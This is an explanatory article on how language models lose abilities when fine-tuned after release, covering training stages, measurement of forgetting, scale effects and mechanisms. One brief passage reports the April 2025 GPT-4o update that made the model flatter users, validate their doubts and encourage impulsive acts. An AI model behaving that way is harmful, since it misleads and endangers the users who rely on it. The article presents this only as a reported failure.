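# Forgetting and Interference When Deployed AI Models Are Fine-Tuned Again

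## What happens when a released model is trained again?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. What it has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. After a model is released, its developers often keep training it to add skills or remove habits that users complained about, and other companies adapt it to their own work. This later training changes the same numbers that store the old abilities, so a model can get better at one thing and worse at another. Researchers call severe loss of old abilities catastrophic forgetting and have studied it since 1989.

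A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data or tasks. Post-training is all the training after a model has learned to predict text from a large general corpus.

### From raw text to release

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), documents every stage in the life of a family of open models, which few developers do.

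The first stage is pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. Ai2 followed the main run with a shorter "midtraining" stage and then a stage that lengthens the text the model can take in. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has had little training in responding to people.

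Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies that practice by training the model to imitate example answers to prompts. It uses the same loss as pretraining, but computes it only over the answer's tokens. People used to write most of these examples. For Olmo 3, they came largely from two families of strong open models, Qwen and DeepSeek, according to Nathan Lambert, who worked on it. He reviews the history of such recipes in Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*.

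Next comes preference training, where the data are pairs of answers to one prompt, with a mark on the better of the two. OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe of 2022 first trained a separate reward model to predict human choices and then trained the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint and asks, for each answer, how much likelier the model in training now makes that answer than the frozen copy does. If r is the logarithm of that ratio, the loss is

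−log σ(β · (r_better − r_worse)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the gap between the two answers widens, and a larger β means that a smaller gap is enough, so the model strays less from where it began. For Olmo 3, Ai2 did not need people to rank the answers. It made pairs from a bigger and a smaller model of the same family.

The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model trains on its own attempts, each given a score called a reward, without being shown how to solve the problem. With verifiable rewards, the score comes from a program that checks, for example, whether the final number matches the known solution or whether the code passes its tests. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

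Some developers depart from the conventional order of stages. *Represented but misread* (2026), which follows several open models checkpoint by checkpoint, lists Apertus 1.5 as going from SFT to RL, then to DPO and a final alignment stage, while one branch of Olmo 3 applies RL directly to the base model. Timbers, who worked on Olmo 3, says that nearly all the leading recipes have dropped DPO and include preferences in the RL rewards. The developers of several of the largest 2026 models instead train separate specialist models and combine them by on-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores the student's own outputs token by token.

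### How far a model has moved

Many of these methods need a number for how much a model's behaviour has changed. The usual one is the KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities P and Q over the same answers:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · ln(P(y) / Q(y)).

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, A and B. The old checkpoint gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1. After more training, the new checkpoint gives each 0.5. KL(new‖old), which would be zero if the probabilities had not changed, is then 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

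KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. For the same pair, KL(old‖new) is 0.37. It is also 0.37 for a different new checkpoint that gives answer A a probability of 0.999 and has almost dropped answer B, but KL(new‖old) for that checkpoint is only 0.10. KL(new‖old) averages over the new model's answers, so it barely reflects the loss of an answer that the new model almost never produces.

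If the old model is the target, KL(old‖new) is the forward divergence and KL(new‖old) is the reverse. Wolfe shows in *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs* that SFT amounts to minimising a forward divergence from the example answers, and RL with a KL penalty to minimising a reverse divergence from an ideal, reward-weighted model. Explanations of why models forget differently under the two methods rely heavily on this difference.

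In RL, the penalty is usually KL(new‖old) multiplied by a small coefficient and subtracted from the reward. It can be very small. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) re-ran post-training on Ai2's small OLMo 2 1B with a coefficient of 0.01 and a reward of ten times the checker's score. If the checker scores a correct answer as 1, that answer earns a reward of 10, while shifting the probabilities of two one-token answers from 90–10 to 50–50 adds a penalty of about 0.005.

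### After release: restart or continue

A developer who wants a better version has two places to start. One is the base model, with all of post-training done again. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this approach for GPT-4o, which had by then received five major updates in about a year. Each update involved new post-training, which the paper explains as taking a pre-trained base model through SFT and then RL.

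Training can also start from the released checkpoint. Ai2 made Olmo 3.1 Think 32B this way. Its *Olmo 3.1* page describes the change as "another 3 weeks of RL", and VentureBeat quotes the institute as saying that it resumed the original RL run on 224 GPUs. Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, updates its Composer model much more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop that serves a checkpoint to users, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the weights, checks the result for regressions and deploys it, as often as every five hours. These frequent updates keep the training nearly on-policy, meaning that the model learns from outputs it has only just produced.

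Restarting discards the faults of the old version's post-training, along with anything good that the new data and rewards fail to teach again. A user would say that the model forgot a skill lost this way, although strictly the new checkpoint never had it. The neutral term is regression, which means any measured worsening of a new version relative to the one it replaces, whatever the cause. Continuing from the old version is usually cheaper and keeps everything that the new training leaves alone, but it also passes any damage on to the next version.

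How much is lost by restarting from the base model depends on what post-training had added. *Intern-S1* (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned starting points on a small scientific model. The instruction-tuned start did better in coding, and the developers guess that earlier post-training had taught real skill there. In other areas the two performed similarly, perhaps because post-training had only brought out what the base model could already do.

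*Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) describes a small Tamil project that tried both continuing from a released checkpoint and restarting from the base model in a single month. The team opened a preview chat model to the public for four days in October 2026, and it failed many of its visitors. They tried to repair it by training further from that checkpoint, but the result never met their acceptance criterion. They also restarted from the base model, training on 170,386 conversations. That version chatted better but translated worse from English to Tamil, and they did not release it. The model they released came from a second restart on a revised data mix, and an AI judge preferred it to the preview model by a net 30 points on 100 prompts. Because the data changed along with the starting point, it is unclear how much the restart itself contributed.

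Outsiders also retrain released models, often more heavily than the word "fine-tuning" suggests. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor continued pretraining on a mix dominated by code, then ran a short SFT phase, then RL. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* announcement names the same Kimi checkpoint as the new version's base, so it is unclear how much of Composer 2's own training carried over. The SEA-LION project gave two of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models further pretraining for Southeast Asian languages, and *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) lists preserving the models' existing reasoning and coding ability as an aim of that stage. Outsiders often have to start from a finished assistant. *When to Review* (2026), a study of how to schedule old material during updates, uses instruction-tuned checkpoints because that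 is the realistic case for practitioners.

Ordinary customers mostly use a lighter method, in which they upload examples and the developer's service runs the fine-tuning. OpenAI is phasing this service out. According to its *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and even active customers cannot start new jobs after January 6, 2027. Their tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models. Anyone with the hardware can still retrain a model whose weights are public.

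### Four kinds of loss

People use several terms for what goes wrong in all this, often as if they meant the same thing.

A model forgets when further training makes it worse at something the earlier checkpoint did correctly or reliably. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Qwen 2.5 models trained through SFT to answer science questions reached high accuracy only with substantial losses on general benchmarks they had previously done well on.

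Interference occurs when training a model on one task worsens its performance on another. It can cause forgetting when the model learns the tasks one after another. It also occurs when the model learns them together, in which case there may be no earlier ability to lose. Lambert writes in his notes on Interconnects that mixing mathematics, code and agent tasks in one RL run "eventually trades capabilities off against each other".

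The alignment tax is the capability a model loses because developers trained it to follow human preferences or safety rules. For example, if a developer teaches a model to decline requests for help with poisons and the model then does worse on an ordinary toxicology exam, the drop in its score is the alignment tax.

A model loses safety behaviour when training for some other purpose weakens a restraint it used to show. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company began a full rollback within days.

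These categories overlap, because forgetting and interference describe how a loss happens, while the other two terms describe what the developer gained and gave up. In the GPT-4o episode, interference between rewards caused a loss of safety behaviour. Forgetting was probably not the cause, because OpenAI builds its updates from a base model. The distinction matters because rehearsing old material can help a model that has forgotten something, but it would do little about a reward that favours flattery.

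### An old problem and a hope about size

A network must change its weights to learn anything new, and those changes can make it forget what it learned before. Stability is how well a model keeps its old abilities, and plasticity is how well it gains new ones. The difficulty of having both predates language models.

McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, showed that a neural network can quickly lose what it has learned when it is trained on something new. French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999) reports the results. A small network was trained on the 17 sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, then on the 17 that involve adding two. Within one to five rounds of the new sums, its score on the old ones had fallen to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network could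 not answer any of them. People who learn a second list of word pairs after a first forget the first one gradually. French attributes the difference to the network's single set of shared weights, which also allows it to generalise.

Phil Hetherington presented a possible solution to interference at a 1993 workshop. French's report on the workshop, also titled *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, says that interference virtually disappeared in networks that had first trained on a large body of similar items. This prior knowledge made the networks encode new items with less overlap, so learning one disturbed the others less.

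Pretraining looks like that remedy on a much larger scale, and for a while the evidence supported the comparison. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, taught pretrained image models to classify one set of five classes and then another. A model with 5.7 million parameters (individual weights) lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first set, while one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent. Without pretraining, larger networks forgot about as much as smaller ones, so size alone did not help. In the bigger pretrained models, the internal representations of different classes overlapped less, just as in 1993. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) cites another explanation, that pretraining leaves the weights in flatter regions, where small changes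 to the weights have little effect on the loss.

Most of that work concerned images, but the results for language models are less encouraging. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) finds that large models keep more, while small ones can lose up to 80% of the progress they made in pretraining. But *RL's Razor* compared Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and found the same trade-off between new and old skills at every size. The two image tasks from 2022 resembled the models' pretraining data, and the largest model was fifteen times the size of the smallest, compared with less than five times for Qwen. Either difference might explain the disagreement.

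*A Deafening Silence* (2026) offers another explanation. In the Pythia family of language models, forgetting fell from 3.1 nats (units of loss, in natural logarithms) at 160 million parameters to 0.10 at 12 billion. But the larger models had been trained on far less new text per parameter, and when the researchers extended the training, they found that forgetting at scale was "deferred rather than absent". A large model may therefore look unharmed after fine-tuning because the training was short.

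## How is forgetting measured, and how much of it is there?

Comparing a model's scores on the same exam before and after training, the obvious way to look for forgetting, can miss most of what changed because newly correct answers offset newly wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly before training. If it then fails 80 of those but correctly answers 80 that it used to fail, its score is still 80%, even though it has lost one in ten of its original correct answers.

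Whether that matters depends on whether a gain in one place makes up for a loss in another. On a test of long division it does, because the questions are interchangeable samples of one skill. Facts are not interchangeable in this way. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. Similarly, a company whose product relies on the model knowing a particular programming library gets no benefit from the model's improved recall of history.

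### Counting losses and gains separately

Harmon and colleagues therefore compare the two exams question by question. They define forgetting as the share of all questions that went from right to wrong, and backward transfer as the share that went from wrong to right. In the example both are 8%. The change in the average score shows only the difference between them, which is zero.

Average scores can hide forgetting in real models too. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder by further pretraining its general Qwen2.5 model on code. Judging by average scores, the 7-billion-parameter version forgot little. But a question-by-question comparison, corrected for guessing, found that it lost the correct answer on 7.6% of questions and gained it on 6.2%.

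The correction is necessary because some changes on a multiple-choice exam are only luck. A model that guesses evenly among four options is wrong three times for every time it is right. So 200 wrong answers imply about 67 lucky ones, and the model in the example really knew about 733 answers, not 800. For accuracy a and k options, the lucky share is (1 − a)/(k − 1). To estimate how much forgetting is luck, the researchers multiply the lucky share before training by the share of wrong answers after it:

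F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) · (1 − a_after).

They subtract this from the raw forgetting and treat any negative result as zero. The chance term for gains has the same value. In the example it is 0.2/3 · 0.2, or 1.3%, which leaves 6.7% forgotten and 6.7% gained. If accuracy instead falls from 80% to 70% and no question improves, raw forgetting is 10%, the chance term is 0.2/3 · 0.3, or 2%, and the corrected figure is 8%. (The paper gives about 6% for such a fall, which does not follow from its formula.)

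A model also cannot forget more than it had learned. The most it can forget is (k · a − 1)/(k − 1), where k is the number of answer options and a is its accuracy before fine-tuning. For a model that scores 80% on four-option questions, this limit is 73.3%, so a loss of 6.7% of the exam is about 9% of what the model had learned. The limit matters most for weak models, which may seem to forget little because they had learned little.

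The correction is probably too small. It gives a question that the model got right by luck the same chance of going wrong later as any other question, 20% in the example. But if the model still does not know the answer and guesses again, it will be wrong 75% of the time. Then about 50 of the 67 lucky answers turn wrong, not 13, and another 50 wrong answers turn right, even though the model's knowledge has not changed. Real models may not guess so evenly, and one that picks the same wrong option every time produces no changes at all. The true figure depends on the model, so it is better to measure it.

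### Telling damage from noise

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Harmon and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, at which a model can reason its way to different answers on different runs. A tester can measure this variation by running the unchanged model twice and counting the answers that differ. If the second run loses 30 correct answers and gains 30 others, training could explain only about 50 of the 80 losses in the example.

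One of their comparisons is close to such a control. INTELLECT-2 is a version of the reasoning model QwQ-32B that the company Prime Intellect trained further with RL. It hardly improved on the mathematics it was trained for, and the researchers suspect that the model had barely changed. After the correction for guessing, 1.3% of answers still went from right to wrong, and 1.4% went from wrong to right. A loss of one or two percent may therefore be just noise for a strong model of that size. Weaker models guess more, so their noise is probably higher.

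A further check is whether the average has really moved. If training made no difference overall, each changed answer would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a coin. The paired test, which statisticians call McNemar's test, compares the imbalance with what coin tosses would produce:

z = (lost − gained)/√(lost + gained).

If a model loses 60 correct answers and gains 40 on 1,000 questions, z is 20/√100, or 2. Chance alone produces an imbalance at least that large about one time in 20. If it loses 210 and gains 190, the score falls by the same two points, but z is only 1, which chance produces often. The strength of the evidence from a two-point drop therefore depends on how many answers changed in total, which a report with only the two averages omits.

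The paired test cannot detect losses that are cancelled out by gains. If a model loses 80 correct answers and gains 80 others, z is zero, and only a repeat run of the old model can show whether that many answers normally change between runs. Testers also have to allow for the number of tests they run. If they check 100 separate subjects, about five will pass the threshold of 2 by chance even when nothing has changed.

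### What each stage of training costs

The study covers nearly 30 pairs of models, each consisting of a checkpoint and the version that further training made from it. Most of the models belong to the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and have between 3 and 32 billion parameters. The study tested them on 12 public multiple-choice benchmarks, which divide into about 100 subjects, and the models usually wrote out their reasoning before answering. It used models that developers had already released, so the results reflect training recipes used in practice, but those recipes differ in many ways at once.

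The table gives a selection of the results, as percentages of all questions after the correction for guessing.

| Further training | Model | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| | Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7 | 8.2 |
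| | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| | QwQ-32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Light reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| | s1.1 32B | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Heavy reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| | OpenThinker2 32B | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| | Nemotron code reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |
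| | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

With general-purpose recipes, these models lost correct answers on about 3% to 11% of the exam and gained them on a larger share. This loss is far milder than the collapse that McCloskey and Cohen found in 1989. Harmon and colleagues also contrast it with the continual-learning literature, where researchers often train a model on a series of narrow tasks and report severe forgetting.

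Narrow training caused much more forgetting. OpenMath2, a mathematics model trained from Llama 3.1 8B, forgot the answers to 28.8% of the exam questions, more than half of the 54.5% that its starting model had truly known. The OpenThinker models, which trained on a broader mix, forgot much less. But the researchers found no single factor that explained all the results of heavy reasoning training.

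The losses were uneven across subjects. After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3% of the questions in a group labelled "culture", against 5.9% in science and technology. The culture figure is weak evidence, though, because the group contains only two tasks, one on sports and one on recommending films. The gains were largest in mathematics, where R1-Distill-Llama 8B gained 35%.

Some of the gains come from differences in how the models were tested. Base models often ignore instructions about how to answer, so the researchers showed them a few solved examples, while the trained models received only instructions. On MMLU, a large exam of school and professional subjects, the base models also had to answer without writing out their reasoning. A trained model that could write out its reasoning might therefore correctly answer questions that its base model would also have answered correctly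 under the same conditions. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the gain to better use of existing knowledge. Comparisons that start from an instruction-tuned model are the fairest, because both versions can follow the same prompt.

### Right answers in the wrong form

The exam required each model to end with a line such as "Answer: B", which a program read. A correct answer written in another form scored zero, and the question counted as forgotten.

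Failure to answer in the requested format accounts for some of the worst figures. The researchers found that code-reasoning models embedded answers in Python code. When the options were numbers, a model might give the number instead of its letter. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B, which lost 21.4% of the exam relative to its base, often disregarded the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages.

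The wording of the prompt can also create or remove apparent forgetting. In a supplementary test, Harmon and colleagues gave the coding models the exam as a plain chat request without solved examples, and the models seemed to have forgotten a great deal. Asked who had been president of the United States, a coding model might reply and then continue into code, with the answer somewhere in the output. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt removed much of the apparent loss.

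Failure to follow a format is still a fault, because software that expects a letter will break if it receives a program, even if the model can still do the task. But it differs from a lack of knowledge and is probably easier to repair, so testers should count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. Reading a sample of the newly failed answers is often enough to find the problem.

### Abilities that exams miss

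Multiple-choice exams test only part of what people use these models for, and that part may be the least prone to forgetting. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on chemistry questions, tool use and bar-exam questions, then tested nine abilities the model already had. Most of the damage was on tasks that required the model to produce something, such as working code, a mathematical solution or text that followed instructions. Scores on multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, stayed comparatively stable.

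Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, built a much wider set of measurements for this reason. Most of them work at Thomson Reuters, which adapts other companies' models for lawyers. They use 28 existing benchmarks, some of them modified, and sort the results into three groups:

- CAN covers what a model can do when someone prompts it well. It includes knowledge, reasoning, use of a supplied text, and the ability to cope with rephrased questions or other languages.
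- WILL covers what a model does by default, such as whether it attempts a request, how much it covers and how long its answers are.
- HOW covers whether it carries out instructions reliably. This includes producing valid structured output, calling software tools, citing sources and keeping to earlier commitments in a conversation.

Thede and colleagues report each result as a percentage change from the model's original score, so a fall of 16% would take a score of 50 down to 42. These figures are not comparable with those in the table above, which are shares of all the questions in an exam.

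They tested seven instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They trained each model for a single pass on legal or medical material mixed with general data. The SFT mix had 60,000 examples and the DPO mix had 126,000 pairs of answers. These are modest updates that a business might make, and the researchers describe the legal mixes as built for industrial use.

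After legal training, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.7% higher on a standard test of following instructions. A developer who looked only at these scores would have seen no reason to delay a release, but the model's multilingual robustness, measured with mathematics problems and reading questions in a range of languages, had fallen by 16.4%. The training also brought little benefit, at least on public tests. Thede and colleagues tried SFT, DPO and one followed by the other, and none changed the model's score on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, by as much as 1%.

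Multilingual ability was among the most fragile abilities in other models too. Under SFT on legal data, it fell by up to 29.4% in the Llama models but barely fell in the Gemma models. Llama also became 16.6% worse at staying consistent over several turns of conversation. The ability to use a supplied text declined only slightly in every model family.

SFT caused far more forgetting than DPO. The first comparison used different data and learning rates for the two methods, so the researchers ran another in which they matched the number of examples, the share of legal material, the learning rate and the batch size. In that comparison, the average change was −12.66% for SFT and −2.71% for DPO. In the main runs, five of the seven models improved more on LegalBench with DPO than with SFT, which counts against the idea that DPO caused less forgetting because the models learned less from it. On the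 medical tests, however, the models often learned more from SFT.

CapTrack counts changes of style as well as losses of ability, so a fall of 12.66% does not mean that the models lost an eighth of their ability. By CapTrack's measure, SFT made Gemma's answers 39.3% less verbose and Llama's 35.8%, which a lawyer might welcome. In another test, the researchers cut the question off the end of a long prompt to see how a model would handle an incomplete request. Gemma's score fell by 54.9% after SFT because it refused more often, which some users would find unhelpful and others prudent. Thede and colleagues accept that drift of this kind is harmful only in some settings. CapTrack's breadth is useful for finding changes, but someone who knows the application has to decide which ones are losses.

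Fourteen of the 52 metrics also depend on another language model acting as judge. When the researchers rescored them with different judges, the measured changes typically varied by about 1.1 percentage points. This is small compared with the larger drops, but it makes a change of 1% or 2% on those metrics hard to interpret.

### Do larger models forget less?

Harmon and colleagues found that larger models mostly forgot less. After light reasoning training, the 7-billion-parameter model in the s1.1 family forgot 7.7% of the exam, the 14-billion one 5.3% and the 32-billion one 3.9%. The raw losses for the Qwen2.5-Coder models did not fall steadily with size, at 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4% from the smallest to the largest. But the larger models knew more to begin with, and as a share of what each had known, the loss fell steadily from about 13% to 9%.

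Part of this trend may be noise. Smaller models guess more, and the correction for guessing probably doesn't remove all of the resulting changes from the count. Noise would inflate gains as well as losses, and gains in the s1.1 family shrink as model size increases, from 9.1% to 6.2%. The researchers suggest another reason for the shrinking gains: a stronger student has less to learn from its teacher. Repeat runs of each unchanged model would help distinguish between these explanations.

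Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found the opposite. They trained BLOOMZ models on five writing tasks in sequence, such as simplifying text and writing headlines, and measured the percentage drop from the models' initial scores on other tests. On MMLU, the average drop was 9.5% for the 1.1-billion-parameter model and 18.4% for the 7.1-billion-parameter model.

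The starting scores explain most of this. MMLU has four options, so guessing earns 25%. The smallest model began at 27.2% and the largest at 33.1%, and after training both were close to 25%. The formula for the ceiling on forgetting implies that the smallest model had known about 3% of the answers without guessing, and the largest about 11%. Both lost nearly all the knowledge the test could detect, so the largest lost more because it started with more. Luo and colleagues also suggest this explanation. Their result is evidence that the training was destructive at every size, but it is weak evidence about whether size protects a model.

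Thede and colleagues tested newer and much larger models and found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting. The clearest exception was citing sources, where smaller models deteriorated more. With only seven models from three families, they could have missed a moderate effect. Differences between families were easier to see, and the Qwen models were generally steadier than the Llama and Gemma models.

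Other studies disagree on whether larger models forget less. *RL's Razor* found the same trade-off between old and new skills at three sizes. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters forgot much less than one with half a billion when both were trained on a few language pairs. But *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which used LoRA, a method that trains only a small addition to the weights, found more forgetting in larger models. It suggests that larger models may forget less during continued pretraining on large datasets but not during fine-tuning.

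Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies differ in how much and how intensively they train models. In the translation study, forgetting was minimal with little data, began to show at 120,000 sentences and became severe at 54 million sentence pairs, when some specialised translation models failed almost completely on languages outside the training data.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, matters at least as much. Joshi and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 7B to use tools with two combinations of learning rate and batch size. The run with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored only 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task, but kept 9.27 points more of its older abilities. At 14 billion parameters, bad settings still caused catastrophic forgetting and good ones largely avoided it. A study that uses one learning rate for every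 model size may therefore be measuring how well that rate suits each model.

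## Is a forgotten skill erased or only harder to reach?

Harmon and colleagues caution that a model may still store an answer they count as forgotten, and may only have stopped giving it when asked in the usual way. A skill that is only harder to reach is much easier to restore than one that has been erased.

### What an update costs the old task

A gradient lists how steeply a loss rises or falls with each weight. Write g_old and g_new for the gradients of the old and new tasks, and η for the learning rate. Plain gradient descent on the new task moves the weights by −η · g_new, and to a first approximation the old task's loss changes by

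−η · (g_old · g_new).

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, similar weight changes improve both tasks, so the old loss falls. If it is negative, the old loss rises, which researchers call gradient interference.

This kind of interference seems to shrink as models get larger. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) added a small task to pretraining and compared the task's gradient with the gradient from ordinary text on the neurons that carried the task. The cosine similarity, which is zero when two gradients do not overlap, averaged 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters and almost exactly zero in one with a billion.

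A dot product near zero does not make an update harmless. When the model has learned the old task well, its weights sit near the bottom of a valley in the old loss, where g_old is close to zero whatever the new task wants. The next term then dominates. If Δ is the total change in the weights and H is the matrix of the old loss's curvatures, that term is

½ · Δᵀ H Δ = ½ · (distance moved)² · (curvature in that direction).

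At the bottom of a valley no direction curves downwards, so movement can only hurt the old task or leave it alone.

Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss on the old task is ½ · (100x² + y²). The curvatures are 100 and 1, and training has reached the minimum at x = y = 0. A step of 0.1 along x raises the old loss by ½ · 100 · 0.01, or 0.5. The same step along y raises it by only ½ · 1 · 0.01, or 0.005. New training would have to move y by 1.0 to raise the old loss as much as moving x by 0.1.

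*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) attributed forgetting to how far new training moves the weights and how sharply the original loss curves around their starting point. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* by changing the curvature. They pretrained small models with a method that favours regions where the loss is flat, then fine-tuned them on code. At equal performance on code, the pretraining loss of these models had risen by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for conventionally pretrained models. At a billion parameters, a short phase of the same method reduced forgetting after mathematics training by 31%.

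The first-order term returns once the model has left the minimum. At x = 0.1, the old loss has a slope of 10, so a further step of 0.01 adds 0.105, of which 0.1 is first-order. Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) taught three small language models to classify sentiment and then news topics, and followed individual updates. In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, they report that the first-order term accounted for most of the large jumps in old loss they sampled, possibly because the models had already left the minimum.

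Their work also shows that the simple formula can get the sign wrong. Common optimisers use momentum, so each step mixes the current gradient with older ones. In all 13 replayed runs, the current gradient on balance protected the probability of the old answers, while the older gradients reduced it. Forgetting is even harder to forecast. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) presents a first-order model that accurately predicted how small disturbances during fine-tuning would change the result, but all five of the paper's preregistered predictions about forgetting failed on new data.

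### Signs that the skill is still there

We can't tell from this arithmetic why loss on the old task rose. Training may have damaged a stored fact, or the fact may be intact but the model is now more likely to give another answer.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, argue for the second possibility. On their account, a model implicitly infers which task a prompt poses and then applies the matching skill, and fine-tuning mainly shifts the inference:

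P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(task | prompt) · P(answer | task, prompt), summed over tasks.

Suppose a model gets 90% of history questions right when it treats them as history questions, and none otherwise. If fine-tuning on code lowers the chance that it treats them that way from 95% to 10%, its score falls from 85.5% to 9%, although its knowledge of history has not changed. A prompt unlike the fine-tuning data should then bring the skill back. That data is mostly English, so Kotha and colleagues translated the prompts into other languages, which restored some of the lost abilities.

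Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, intervened inside the model instead. They worked with attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information between positions in a text. They identified the ten heads that mattered most for a task, averaged each head's activity while the model read solved examples of the task, and summed the averages. Adding this "function vector" to a later run pushes the model towards that task. In models fine-tuned on a series of other tasks, adding the old task's vector raised scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage, by 7.3 points on average. In another test, subtracting the newest task's vector raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. The 7.3-point gain is somewhat inflated because it uses the best of the five layers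 they tried.

The same experiments show that prompting is an unreliable test. After one series of classification tasks, Llama 2 7B's HellaSwag score fell from 57.9 to 47.4 when the prompt contained only the question, and from 58.9 to 24.2 when it also contained five solved examples, which normally help. A skill that doesn't appear with one prompt may therefore appear with another.

Stronger evidence comes from retraining. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then trained the model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It got almost all of them right,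 and when they repeated this at the end of training on the new people, it still got 96%. The retraining data did not contain those answers, so they must have survived in the weights. Zheng and colleagues call such losses spurious forgetting and attribute them to the first steps on the new task, when its gradient opposed the old task's gradient and undid what the model had learned about how to answer.

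*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed mechanism. If the answers to all the new facts come from one part of the vocabulary, the quickest way to reduce the loss is to make every answer in that part more likely for all questions of that type. This moves the internal representations of the old facts together in one direction. The representations keep their positions relative to one another, but the model now ranks the new answers above the old ones. In a small network trained on invented biographies, recall of the old facts dropped to 12%, yet for 86% of them the right answer still ranked first among the old answers. As the model learned the new facts individually, the shift partly reversed and many old answers returned without rehearsal.

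They then tried to undo the shift in OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model. They picked facts that the model mostly knew and fine-tuned it on text about invented people. Recall of the old facts fell from 87% to 28% in 80 steps. For each weight matrix, they took the change since fine-tuning began and removed its strongest direction, which held about 15% of the change by squared size. Recall rose to 77%. Removing a random direction of the same size left recall at 28%.

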